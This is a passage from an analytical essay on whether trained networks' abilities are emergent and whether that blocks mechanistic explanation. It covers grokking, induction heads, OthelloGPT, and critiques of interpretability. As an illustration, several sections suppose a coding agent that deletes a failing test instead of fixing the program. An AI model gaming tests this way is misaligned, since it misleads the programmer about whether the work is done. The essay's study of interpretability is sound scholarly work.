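The suddenness was useful here because researchers have a short list of changes to investigate when an ability appears between two neighboring saved copies of the network. They have no such starting point when an ability builds up over the whole of training.

The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers picked the 16 heads because they helped on one prompt, then measured their combined effect on that same prompt. Different prompts for the same task often became solvable at different times. When the researchers compared the copying task's top heads across prompts in the largest models, the overlap averaged 23%, which is well above the 5% expected by chance but still means that much of the explanation changes with the prompt. The saved copies are also mostly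 1,000 training steps apart, so a jump that looks sudden could have taken up to 0.7% of the run.

To study why an attention pattern can be hard to learn, the researchers used cellular automata, simple worlds like the Game of Life but arranged in a row. Each cell's next state depends on three neighboring cells in the current row, and the network has to predict the rows that follow. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows grew to 256 cells, the loss stayed flat for longer and then dropped abruptly. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention toward the right three cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps at every length they tried.

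The row length changed only how hard it was for the network to find the three cells that mattered. Those cells and the kind of rule it had to learn stayed the same, but the change in difficulty turned a smooth learning curve into a sudden one. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that we can infer little from the shape of a learning curve about whether the learned mechanism can be understood.

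### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

All of these explanations concern small models or narrow tasks. The largest Pythia model in the study has less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to more sophisticated abilities. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Barez and colleagues add that grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. These cases show that a sudden ability can have a mechanistic explanation, but they don't show that researchers could find one for every sudden ability of a much larger model.

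Explaining a jump also doesn't let anyone predict when it will happen. The restricted loss depends on five frequencies that the researchers identified from the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come, even with their measures. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behavior is retrospective in this way.

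Induction heads are a partial exception. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when they form:

training tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size, the number of text passages the model processes before each update to its weights, and C is the passage length in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for a batch of 16 and about 407 million for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

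In a more theoretical study, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They found that the waiting time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the wait. But in ordinary text, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages reduce the number of updates needed. They suggest that longer passages make the right token harder to find but also contain more repeated phrases to learn from, and that the repetition matters more in ordinary text.

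The formula was fitted to completed runs and does not follow from the two steps induction heads use to copy. But knowing the mechanism made the forecast possible, because the researchers knew what to look for in each saved copy. Nobody yet knows what to look for in the case of most abilities that people would like to forecast.

### Smooth curves that hide the mechanism

Researchers may be able to find the mechanism behind a sudden jump and still not know the one behind a smooth curve. For example, the scaling law for a language model's loss has no terms for attention heads or neurons, and it would look much the same whatever algorithms the network had learned.

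Ganguli and colleagues noted that a smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on single tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothesis that language models learn many separate skills abruptly, but at different times because some are needed more often than others in the training text. They also describe a method, by Kangaslahti and colleagues, that groups training examples whose losses change together. This method revealed concepts that models had learned abruptly at identifiable moments, with no sign of these changes in the overall loss curve.

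A network's mechanism can also keep changing after its test scores level off. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows Pythia models as they learn to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". After 512 training steps, the models still preferred the singular every time. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, median accuracy across ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model was 96.9%, and it stayed roughly stable from then on. The paper reports that the circuit nevertheless became sparser while the models went on giving much the same answers. A correct account of the circuit at step 2,000 could therefore be wrong about the finished model.

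## Is anything a trained network does weakly or strongly emergent?

A network's ability can be unexpected and its mechanism unknown without the ability being strongly emergent. Strong emergence requires that even someone with complete knowledge of the parts and their laws could not deduce what the whole does. Someone with that knowledge of a trained network could deduce what it does by doing the arithmetic. Whether anything a network does is weakly emergent is less clear, because the answer depends on the definition and, under Bedau's, on a question that is still open for large models.

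### Calculating an output is deducing it

A trained network's weights, its input, the program that runs it and the seed for any random choices together determine its output. The program multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, layer by layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. Each step follows from earlier ones by arithmetic, so the whole calculation is a deduction of the output from facts about the units and their connections.

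A person could do this arithmetic on paper. GPT-3 would need about 350 billion operations for a single token, at about two per parameter, which would take about 11,000 years at one operation per second. That is impossible in practice, but a behavior is strongly emergent only if nobody could deduce it even with unlimited time.

The same reasoning applies to an ability, which is a pattern across many outputs. There are a million addition problems with two whole numbers below 1,000. Someone could calculate GPT-3's answer to each and count the correct ones, and the results would include every fact about how well it adds such numbers.

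Networks also fail Broad's looser test, in which the archangel can study the parts only in isolation or in other wholes. A unit applies the same function to its inputs in any network, so anyone who knows how single units work and how they are connected can calculate the network's output. If a network followed an extra law that applied only to large arrangements of units, its outputs would differ from the calculated ones, and engineers could detect this by repeating the calculation on another machine.

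Higher-level descriptions can still be useful. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) holds that people can describe a bare language model's function in precise mathematical terms. He also considers the idea that training discovers "emergent mechanisms" that deserve a higher-level description. He objects to describing the bare model in terms of belief, because it cannot check its words against the world.

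### Do chance and rounding errors break the argument?

A chatbot usually picks its next token at random, so the same question can get different answers. But the program gets its random numbers from a generator that calculates them from a seed. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "Nice" 0.1. The program lays these end to end as intervals between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains the next random number. If that number is 0.72, the token is "Lyon", whose interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. If a developer used physical noise instead, nobody could predict the token, but it would still follow from the weights, the input and the number drawn. The unpredictability would come from the noise source, not from how the network's units combine.

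Rounding is a more troublesome case. It can make the same model answer the same prompt differently on different chips, even when the program always picks the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on a set of competition math problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

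The same network can produce different text on different chips because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add the numbers inside a layer in different orders. When two tokens are nearly tied, the small difference that results can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then differs too.

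Cooper and colleagues wrote routines in which the order of the additions depends only on the size of the matrices. In all seven of their test cases, three Nvidia chip designs gave bit-for-bit identical results for the network's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. With the previous best method, the results matched across all three chips in none of the seven cases. So a derivation has to include the order of the additions as one more fact about the program, and including it removes the disagreement in these layers.

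One model's standard prompt contained the date, so test runs that continued past midnight used different prompts. This change in input raised the apparent rate of disagreement between chips from zero to as much as 37.6%, which made the hardware look unpredictable.

Havlík puts more emphasis on how sensitive networks are to their initial weights. He cites *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), which changed one initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The trained models then varied about as much as if every initial weight had been different. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made two copies of a network, altered one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different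 solutions, but this effect faded rapidly as training went on.

These experiments depend on training being deterministic. Without the alteration, the two copies would have stayed identical, so the difference between them can be attributed to one weight. The experiments show that approximate knowledge of the starting point is a poor basis for predicting the result, whereas strong emergence concerns whether someone with complete knowledge could predict it. They also concern training, and once the weights are fixed, how sensitive training was to small changes makes no difference to the outputs. Havlík compares networks with chaotic systems such as the weather. The simplest version of that comparison would suggest that the distance between the copies grows exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found that it did not.

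Consciousness is the one exception the argument can't rule out. If Chalmers is right that nobody could deduce experience from physical facts, and if some network were conscious, its experience would be strongly emergent. Its behavior still wouldn't be, because anything it wrote about its feelings would follow from the weights and the prompt, like any other sentence it produced. We therefore couldn't learn from the calculation whether the network had feelings.

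### Surprise, or a missing shortcut

Many network abilities are weakly emergent under Chalmers's definition. Someone who knew only that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token would be unlikely to expect it to add numbers, though a student who has grown up with chatbots might.

Under Bedau's stricter definition, a network's output is weakly emergent only if nobody could derive it except by simulation, which here means running the network or doing equivalent work. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that a shortcut may exist even if none is known. People who call a network ability weakly emergent in Bedau's sense usually have evidence only that no shortcut is known.

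For some networks, a shortcut certainly exists. The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 passes two numbers through hundreds of neurons, but anyone who has worked out its method can predict its answer by adding the numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like dividing the number of steps by 4 to find how far a glider has moved, so the network's addition is not weakly emergent by Bedau's standard.

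Nobody knows whether a single pass through a large model is weakly or strongly emergent. One difficulty is that computational irreducibility is defined for processes that can continue indefinitely. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define it for the nth step of a process and prove that no calculation of an irreducible process's nth state can be faster than the simulation. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that a simpler definition, which requires going through every earlier step to reach step n, would wrongly exclude a process that can be followed only through slightly different steps. Neither definition fits a single pass easily, because a network has a fixed number of layers and so n can't grow.

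A theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, stated in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), also limits how much a single pass can do in sequence. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a circuit of simple logic gates can compute its pass. The circuit gets wider for longer texts, but the longest chain of gates from input to output does not grow. A pass therefore has few steps in sequence that a shortcut could skip. The theorem does not settle whether anyone could do less arithmetic in total.

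Bedau's kind of emergence is more plausible when a model writes a long answer, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this feedback as the exception to the limit on sequential computation. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can simulate any logic circuit with T gates. The paper also states that a fixed transformer can run any algorithm, given suitable prompts and enough output.

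Suppose, then, that a model generates the R pentomino grid by grid, without mistakes, and ends with a sentence on whether the pattern has settled down. Any shortcut for predicting that sentence would also be a shortcut for predicting what the pattern does, so the sentence can't be predicted by a shortcut if the pattern has none.

That is still uncertain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that cellular automata, many-body mechanics and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, so no amount of parallel work can replace the intermediate steps. The hypothesis is about the hardest cases. Most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be easy even where an exact one is not.

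Training is the other plausible candidate, since every update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. Sensitivity to the initial weights doesn't settle it, though, because a process can be extremely sensitive and still have a formula. The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is a textbook example of chaos, and yet its value after n steps is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀)

In the small networks that He and colleagues trained on modular addition, the random starting weights indicate which frequency will dominate each neuron, so researchers can predict part of the result before training starts. Nobody can make a similar prediction about a large language model's abilities from its starting weights.

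### A simpler description inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues set a standard that is nearly the opposite of Bedau's. They count a capability as emergent only if the network contains a coarse-grained description, a small set of variables that predicts the behavior and "screens off" the details beneath it, meaning that someone who knows those variables could not improve the prediction by also learning the individual weights and activations. Such a description is a shortcut, and Bedau's weak emergence requires that there be no shortcut, so the two standards classify the familiar examples differently.

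| Case | Bedau: derivable only by simulation? | Krakauer and colleagues' standard: a simpler description that still predicts? |
|---|---|---|
| A lone glider | No | Yes, its position and shape |
| The R pentomino settling down | Yes, as far as anyone knows | None known |
| Addition modulo 113 in a small transformer | No | Yes, rotation around a circle |
| A large language model's next token | Unproven | Found only for some narrow tasks |

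They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple and nearly identical components produce complicated structure by following simple rules. Their example is quartz. When enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, the crystal becomes piezoelectric, which means that squeezing it produces a voltage. Nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the structure comes largely from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the components one by one.

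Krakauer and colleagues don't accept outward behavior as evidence of emergence in knowledge-in systems such as language models. They want to see both the local mechanism and the global property that it supports. The order in a crystal must have come from the way its atoms interact, but when a language model answers history questions, the order in its answers may simply have come from its training text. In the extreme case, as they see it, a network could match every detail of its data with a detail of its own and need no coarse-grained description, and its test scores might look just as good.

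I think this demand is sensible, though it gives "emergence" a narrower meaning than most philosophers would. The usual part-whole definitions don't exclude a property just because training produced it.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

Their most promising example is a network that plays the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares played in each game, with a different token for each of 60 squares. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board.

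After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on the full test was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probes had an error rate of about 1.7%, but simple linear probes never got below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training linear probes on that distinction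 instead raised their accuracy from about 75% to over 99%.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction that represents "mine" or "yours" on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it.

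Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible case of emergence, and note that it doesn't involve comparing models of different sizes. They don't give a firmer verdict because they think there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the legal moves, and because a study they cite concluded that the supposed model of the board amounts to a "bag of heuristics".

Their doubt about causation seems too strong. The drop from 2.72 errors to 0.10 is large, and later work supports it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once and still got almost no errors. They also found a more compact description of the board, which combines one set of vectors for the squares with another for their contents. It needs about 58% as many parameters as a separate linear probe for each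 square and is almost as accurate. The earlier paper contains a better reason for caution. Late in the game, the legal moves are often correct in an earlier layer than the whole board is, so the network must sometimes compute them in another way.

The heuristics objection is about how the network works out the board. OthelloGPT seems to use a great many local rules, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere. For example, one neuron responds if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. When they replaced such neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when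 they removed the neurons its performance fell sharply.

A board that comes out of a messy collection of rules can still be a coarse-grained description, in the same way that pressure is one even though it comes from a mess of colliding molecules. What matters for screening off is whether the board is enough to predict the next move:

P(next move | board, order of earlier moves) = P(next move | board)

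This can be tested directly because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports results by Vafa and colleagues on two versions of OthelloGPT. The version trained on random games treats such sequences alike, but the version trained on championship games can predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board.

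The same design of network passes the test with one set of training games and fails it with another. The better version passes only approximately. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. By Krakauer and colleagues' standard, I would call the board in that version emergent, though imperfectly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven other language models also learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello, so this is probably not specific to one network.

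### What does Havlík think is impossible?

Havlík would call OthelloGPT's abilities emergent without any of these tests. For him, an ability is emergent if the neurons produce it together and no neuron has it alone, regardless of whether scores jump, which metric researchers use, or whether examples in a prompt helped. In that sense he is right about nearly every network, since hardly any ability belongs to a single neuron.

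He also holds that nobody can deduce these abilities from the neurons, but his wording shifts between very different claims. In one place he says prediction is "practically impossible". In another he says there is "no analytical way" to get from the neurons to the behavior of the whole, or back again. Elsewhere he says there is no satisfactory way even in principle.

If he means that the deduction is difficult in practice, he has a good case for large models, but only about what researchers can currently do. If he means that it is impossible in principle, he contradicts his own statement that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that the deduction may use facts about individual neurons but not their connections. The claim would then be true but not very interesting, since nobody could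 deduce what a radio does from its parts without knowing how they are connected either.

On the most charitable reading, Havlík is describing weak emergence. He quotes Bedau on "underivability except by simulation" and suggests that a network's abilities cannot be inferred "except by making them occur" in training. This is compatible with determinism and may well be true of training. But he offers it as a hypothesis, by analogy with cellular automata, and the analogy does not show that the abilities can't be inferred without training the network.

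The modular addition network is a good test of the stronger claim, because Havlík says nobody can deduce a network's generalization. The researchers' description of its neurons implies that the right answer gets the highest score for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data. What the whole network does can therefore be deduced from what its parts do. The deduction is only as exact as the description, but the description held up when the researchers tested it by intervening on the network.

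Havlík could reply that the researchers already knew the network could add, and that this guided their search. He makes a similar point about thermodynamics, saying that physicists had to look at the large scale to complete their derivations from the small scale. This reply fairly describes how the discovery happened, but someone shown the finished derivation can check it without having seen the network add.

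His argument is stronger in the other direction, from behavior to mechanism. Someone who knows that a network adds modulo 113 can't infer which frequencies its neurons use, and networks trained with different settings can use different ones. But someone who knows that a pocket calculator adds can't infer how its circuits do it either, and few people would call its arithmetic emergent for that reason.

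The remaining difficulty is practical, and it is considerable. OthelloGPT has only 25 million parameters and plays a game whose rules fit in a paragraph, yet short rules describe fewer than half of the neurons in its sixth layer. Some of the others may need longer rules, and some may only make sense as groups. Researchers may also be looking at these neurons in the wrong way, as happened with modular multiplication, which seemed to need a much messier algorithm until someone reordered the numbers.

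## Does emergence show that an agent's behavior cannot be explained from its network?

Some writers blame emergence itself for the difficulty of explaining large networks. If they are right, the difficulty is permanent and better tools will not remove it. Their argument has three steps:

1. The capabilities behind an agent's behavior are emergent.
2. Nobody can explain an emergent property of a whole from its parts.
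3. So nobody can explain the agent's behavior from its network.

Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a newsletter article, comes close to saying that emergence prevents us from explaining an agent's behavior from its network. Its author applauds mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside networks, but concludes from a general knowledge of "emergent orders" that there will be limits to explaining any network, "even one far simpler than modern frontier AI models". Havlík likewise writes that trying to demystify emergence with a mechanistic explanation "is not a satisfactory goal".

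### The same word in both premises

The conclusion follows only if "emergent" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. The evidence that an agent's capabilities are emergent is usually that scores jump between smaller and larger models, which is emergence in the scaling sense. But only strongly emergent properties cannot be explained from the parts, and a trained network's outputs are not strongly emergent, because they follow from its weights and input by arithmetic.

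Keeping one meaning throughout gives a different argument each time.

| Meaning of "emergent" | Are an agent's capabilities like this? | Does it rule out explanation from the parts? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models have it and smaller ones lack it | Some are, though how suddenly they appear is disputed | No. Induction heads explain a sudden gain | Smaller models may have given no warning of the behavior |
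| The whole has it and no single part does | Nearly all are | No. A pocket calculator's arithmetic is like this too | An explanation must include how the parts are connected |
| It is unexpected, given the low-level rules (Chalmers's weak emergence) | Many are | No. People can explain things that once surprised them | Knowing how a network works in general is not enough to foresee what it will do |
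| Only a simulation can derive it (Bedau's weak emergence) | Unproven for large models | It rules out only a derivation that is shorter than the simulation | Nobody may be able to work out the exact behavior without running the agent |
| Nobody could deduce it even in principle (strong emergence) | No | Yes, if explaining means deducing | Nothing, because the capabilities are not emergent in this sense |

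Several of these conclusions are worth knowing, but none of them is step 3.

In scientific practice, "emergence" almost always means weak emergence, in which a phenomenon is grounded in a system's components and their interactions, according to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). A scientist who calls a capability emergent therefore usually implies that an explanation from the parts exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Everyday definitions can be misread as denying this. CSET's explainer describes emergent systems as ones "that cannot be explained simply by looking at their parts". This is sensible advice about method, but a reader who overlooks the word "simply" will take it to mean that such an explanation is impossible, which the explainer rejects.

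The claim about far simpler networks is easier to test because researchers have explained some of them. Their account of the small transformer that adds modulo 113 is not perfectly exact, but its limits are very different from those step 3 asserts.

Explaining an agent's behavior is also different from explaining its capabilities. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Nobody may be able to explain how its network became able to write code. But the agent could have fixed the program, and the reason it deleted the test may be much smaller and easier to find. Similarly, a detective can explain why a witness lied without knowing how brains produce speech.

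### Four things "explain" can mean

A person who asks for an explanation of the deleted test might want any of four things:

- A derivation, which shows that the deletion follows from the network's weights, its inputs, the program that runs it and any random numbers.
- A prediction, which would have told the programmer beforehand that the agent would delete the test.
- The causes, meaning the components or inputs that made the difference. Researchers can check these by changing them and seeing whether the agent still deletes the test.
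- An intelligible account, one that a person can follow and use.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A programmer who has watched the agent delete tests in nine similar projects can predict what it will do in the tenth without knowing anything about its network. Someone who wrote out all the arithmetic would have a complete derivation, but nobody could read it, because each token takes billions of operations.

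Weak emergence in Bedau's sense limits only prediction that is both exact and faster than running the system. It can't rule out a derivation, because a simulation is a derivation. It also doesn't stop anyone from finding causes. The R pentomino, the Game of Life pattern that nobody knows how to predict without running it, is a good test. The diagram shows it next to a copy with one live cell removed.

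```
R pentomino      one cell removed

. # #            . # .
# # .            # # .
. # .            . # .
```

The full pattern takes 1,103 steps to settle down. The copy with one cell missing takes nine, and ends as four lines of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical forever. That cell therefore makes the difference between a brief burst of activity and a long, irregular spread. We can learn this by running both simulations, without needing a shortcut. Researchers do much the same with a network when they change one component and run it again.

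Whether an explanation is intelligible depends on the reader as well as the system. Bedau had to run Packard's model to learn where its mutation rates would settle, but the reason he offers for the result can be stated in one sentence. In other cases there may be no short explanation, and a person would have only the long derivation. Knowing that an outcome is weakly emergent is not enough to tell whether it has a short explanation.

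### What Hendrycks and Hiscott argue

The best-known argument from complexity against mechanistic interpretability is more careful than the three steps. It appears in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), which responded in part to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published a month earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

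Both sides call networks emergent. Amodei means that training grows a network's mechanisms, as a gardener grows a plant, and that nobody designs them. He takes this as a reason to examine the network's insides. He describes how researchers traced a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and often involve many neurons. The feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" activated one for Austin.

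Hendrycks and Hiscott think explanations of this kind will probably never cover a large model. They compare AI models with the weather, living things and minds, which scientists don't study by tracking every molecule or neuron. They say such systems have emergent properties, which arise once a system is complex enough and which "a smaller number of identical components" would lack. They also describe this as the whole being more than the sum of its parts.

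That definition mixes two comparisons. A property can be missing from a smaller collection of components, or from each component on its own. Neither fact shows that the property is hard to explain. Networks also fit the definition poorly because their components are not identical. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, training adjusts every component individually.

The weather comparison supports the other side more than it first appears to. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but they don't rely on outward patterns alone. They model a mechanism with larger parts, using computers that divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them.

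The essay makes a more serious argument, based on size, that does not depend on emergence. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could hold in mind would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if such a summary were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

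The same reasoning applies to a telephone directory. Nobody can compress a million unrelated numbers into a paragraph, yet the directory is only the sum of its entries, so a system can lack a short description without being emergent. Size alone is also a poor guide to whether a short description exists. A container of gas has vastly more parts than the directory, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature describe it well.

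This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does, but less so against explaining one behavior at a time, which is what researchers usually attempt. The account of the Dallas question is short because it leaves out nearly everything else the model has learned. Biologists likewise need many books to describe an organism, and a doctor looks up only the relevant page.

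Hendrycks and Hiscott's best point is that a summary can leave out rare cases. Much of a model's size may go toward handling these rare cases, which no simple rule covers and which are often the dangerous ones. An account of how an agent usually decides whether to delete files could be right 999 times in 1,000 and miss the case that matters. However, the same worry applies to any simplified account, including the ones they prefer.

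Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They call this top-down, in contrast to the bottom-up study of neurons and circuits. But the patterns are inside the network, and researchers test them by intervening there, so the results still explain behavior from the network, using larger parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore reject step 3 in practice. They are arguing about which parts to study and how to spend research money. A single pattern for honesty also simplifies the network much more than a circuit diagram does, so it should miss at least as many rare cases.

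The essay's claim about the field's record is a separate matter. Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they tried other data. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and the components the researchers found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into features, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

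These are real disappointments, but calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Some findings have held up, including the mechanism for modular addition. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues credited the field with substantial progress in extracting features, finding circuits and changing models' behavior. They were much less sure that this progress makes AI safer. They write that many studies assume it does, but that the assumption is largely untested and other methods might do the same jobs just as well.

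### Is mechanistic explanation reductionist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the bottom-up approach reductionist. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers can safely dismiss this charge. Philosophers of science understand a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized to produce something, so a mechanistic explanation already includes how the parts are arranged.

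Mechanisms also sit inside other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one simple step in a larger process, or study how the channels in its membrane make it fire. Neither level is more mechanistic, or more real, than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, and they expect different divisions to suit different purposes.

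This answers the charge of reductionism, but not the worry about size, because an explanation with many levels can still be too long for anyone to use. It also shows that someone interested in the whole system can still study its mechanisms. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook go further and argue that this interest is a reason to pursue mechanistic interpretability. They think other work on explaining AI divides the problem into pieces and fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that mechanistic methods borrowed from the life sciences could show this.

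A reader's reply to the essay gives a small example of how the two approaches overlap. The reader had trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and found 15 features in one layer that were specific to that training. When the reader removed them one at a time, 13 had no causal effect. The reader then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. This is one person's account of their own study, but it shows how a supposedly bottom-up tool can find the kind of larger pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott want.

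### If rules could explain a model, would rules have built it?

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Cheng (2026) turns this idea into a proof by contradiction in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*.

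For Cheng, fully explaining a language model means having a set of human-readable rules that describes its behavior on every input. Such a set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such set can capture everything the model does, and whatever it leaves out must be what makes the model valuable.

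The proof doesn't depend on emergence, which Cheng dismisses as a name for the puzzle rather than an answer to it. Its weak point is that it infers impossibility from past failures. The rules people managed to write down were inadequate, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be. Researchers who study a trained network can find rules that no specialist would have mentioned in an interview, as they did when they described many of OthelloGPT's neurons with short decision trees.

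"Human-readable" can also mean either that a person can understand each rule or that a person can understand the whole set. A language model already runs on readable instructions, such as multiplying one number by another and adding a third. Written out in full, these instructions reproduce the model's behavior exactly, so they are not weaker than the model, but there are far too many for anyone to understand as a whole. Cheng's argument may well show that no person could understand a complete account of a large model, but it doesn't show that there are no rules.

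Cheng also argues from the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and much else. These factors continuously affect one another, and Cheng thinks discrete language cannot capture that, even in principle. But equations routinely describe variables of this kind, such as the orbits of planets that pull on one another and the cosines and sines in the modular addition network. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have value for science and safety, and recommends that researchers aim for local causal understanding and for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

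### If the only way to know is to run it

A different argument starts from computational irreducibility, which means that no method can find a process's outcome much faster than running the process. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram says the core phenomena of machine learning are fundamentally connected to computational irreducibility. Cheng reports Wolfram's view that forcing learning systems to be understandable would prevent them from using the power of irreducible processes.

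*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post from November 2022, applies the idea to agents. It compares a future AI agent in its environment to an ecosystem. Ecologists struggle to predict how an ecosystem will respond to a new climate or an invasive species, and the post expects similar difficulty with advanced agents. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such an agent will do in a given environment would be to run it there, and data about its internals would offer no shortcut. The post cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. This $1.6 billion project tried to simulate the brain from the neurons up and, according to the post, failed because of irreducibility.

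Nobody has proved that large networks or the agents built on them are irreducible. Even if they are, the post's own sources distinguish explaining behavior from predicting it. The post quotes ecologists who say that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behavior in hindsight by following the chain of interactions, though this may not help them forecast what comes next. An explanation in hindsight is enough for someone investigating why an agent deleted a test.

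Irreducible processes can also have properties that are easy to predict. In the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbors, so no effect can travel faster than one cell per step. We can therefore be certain, without running a simulation, that a cell 2,000 cells away from a lone R pentomino will still be dead when the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, though we learn very little about the pattern from this.

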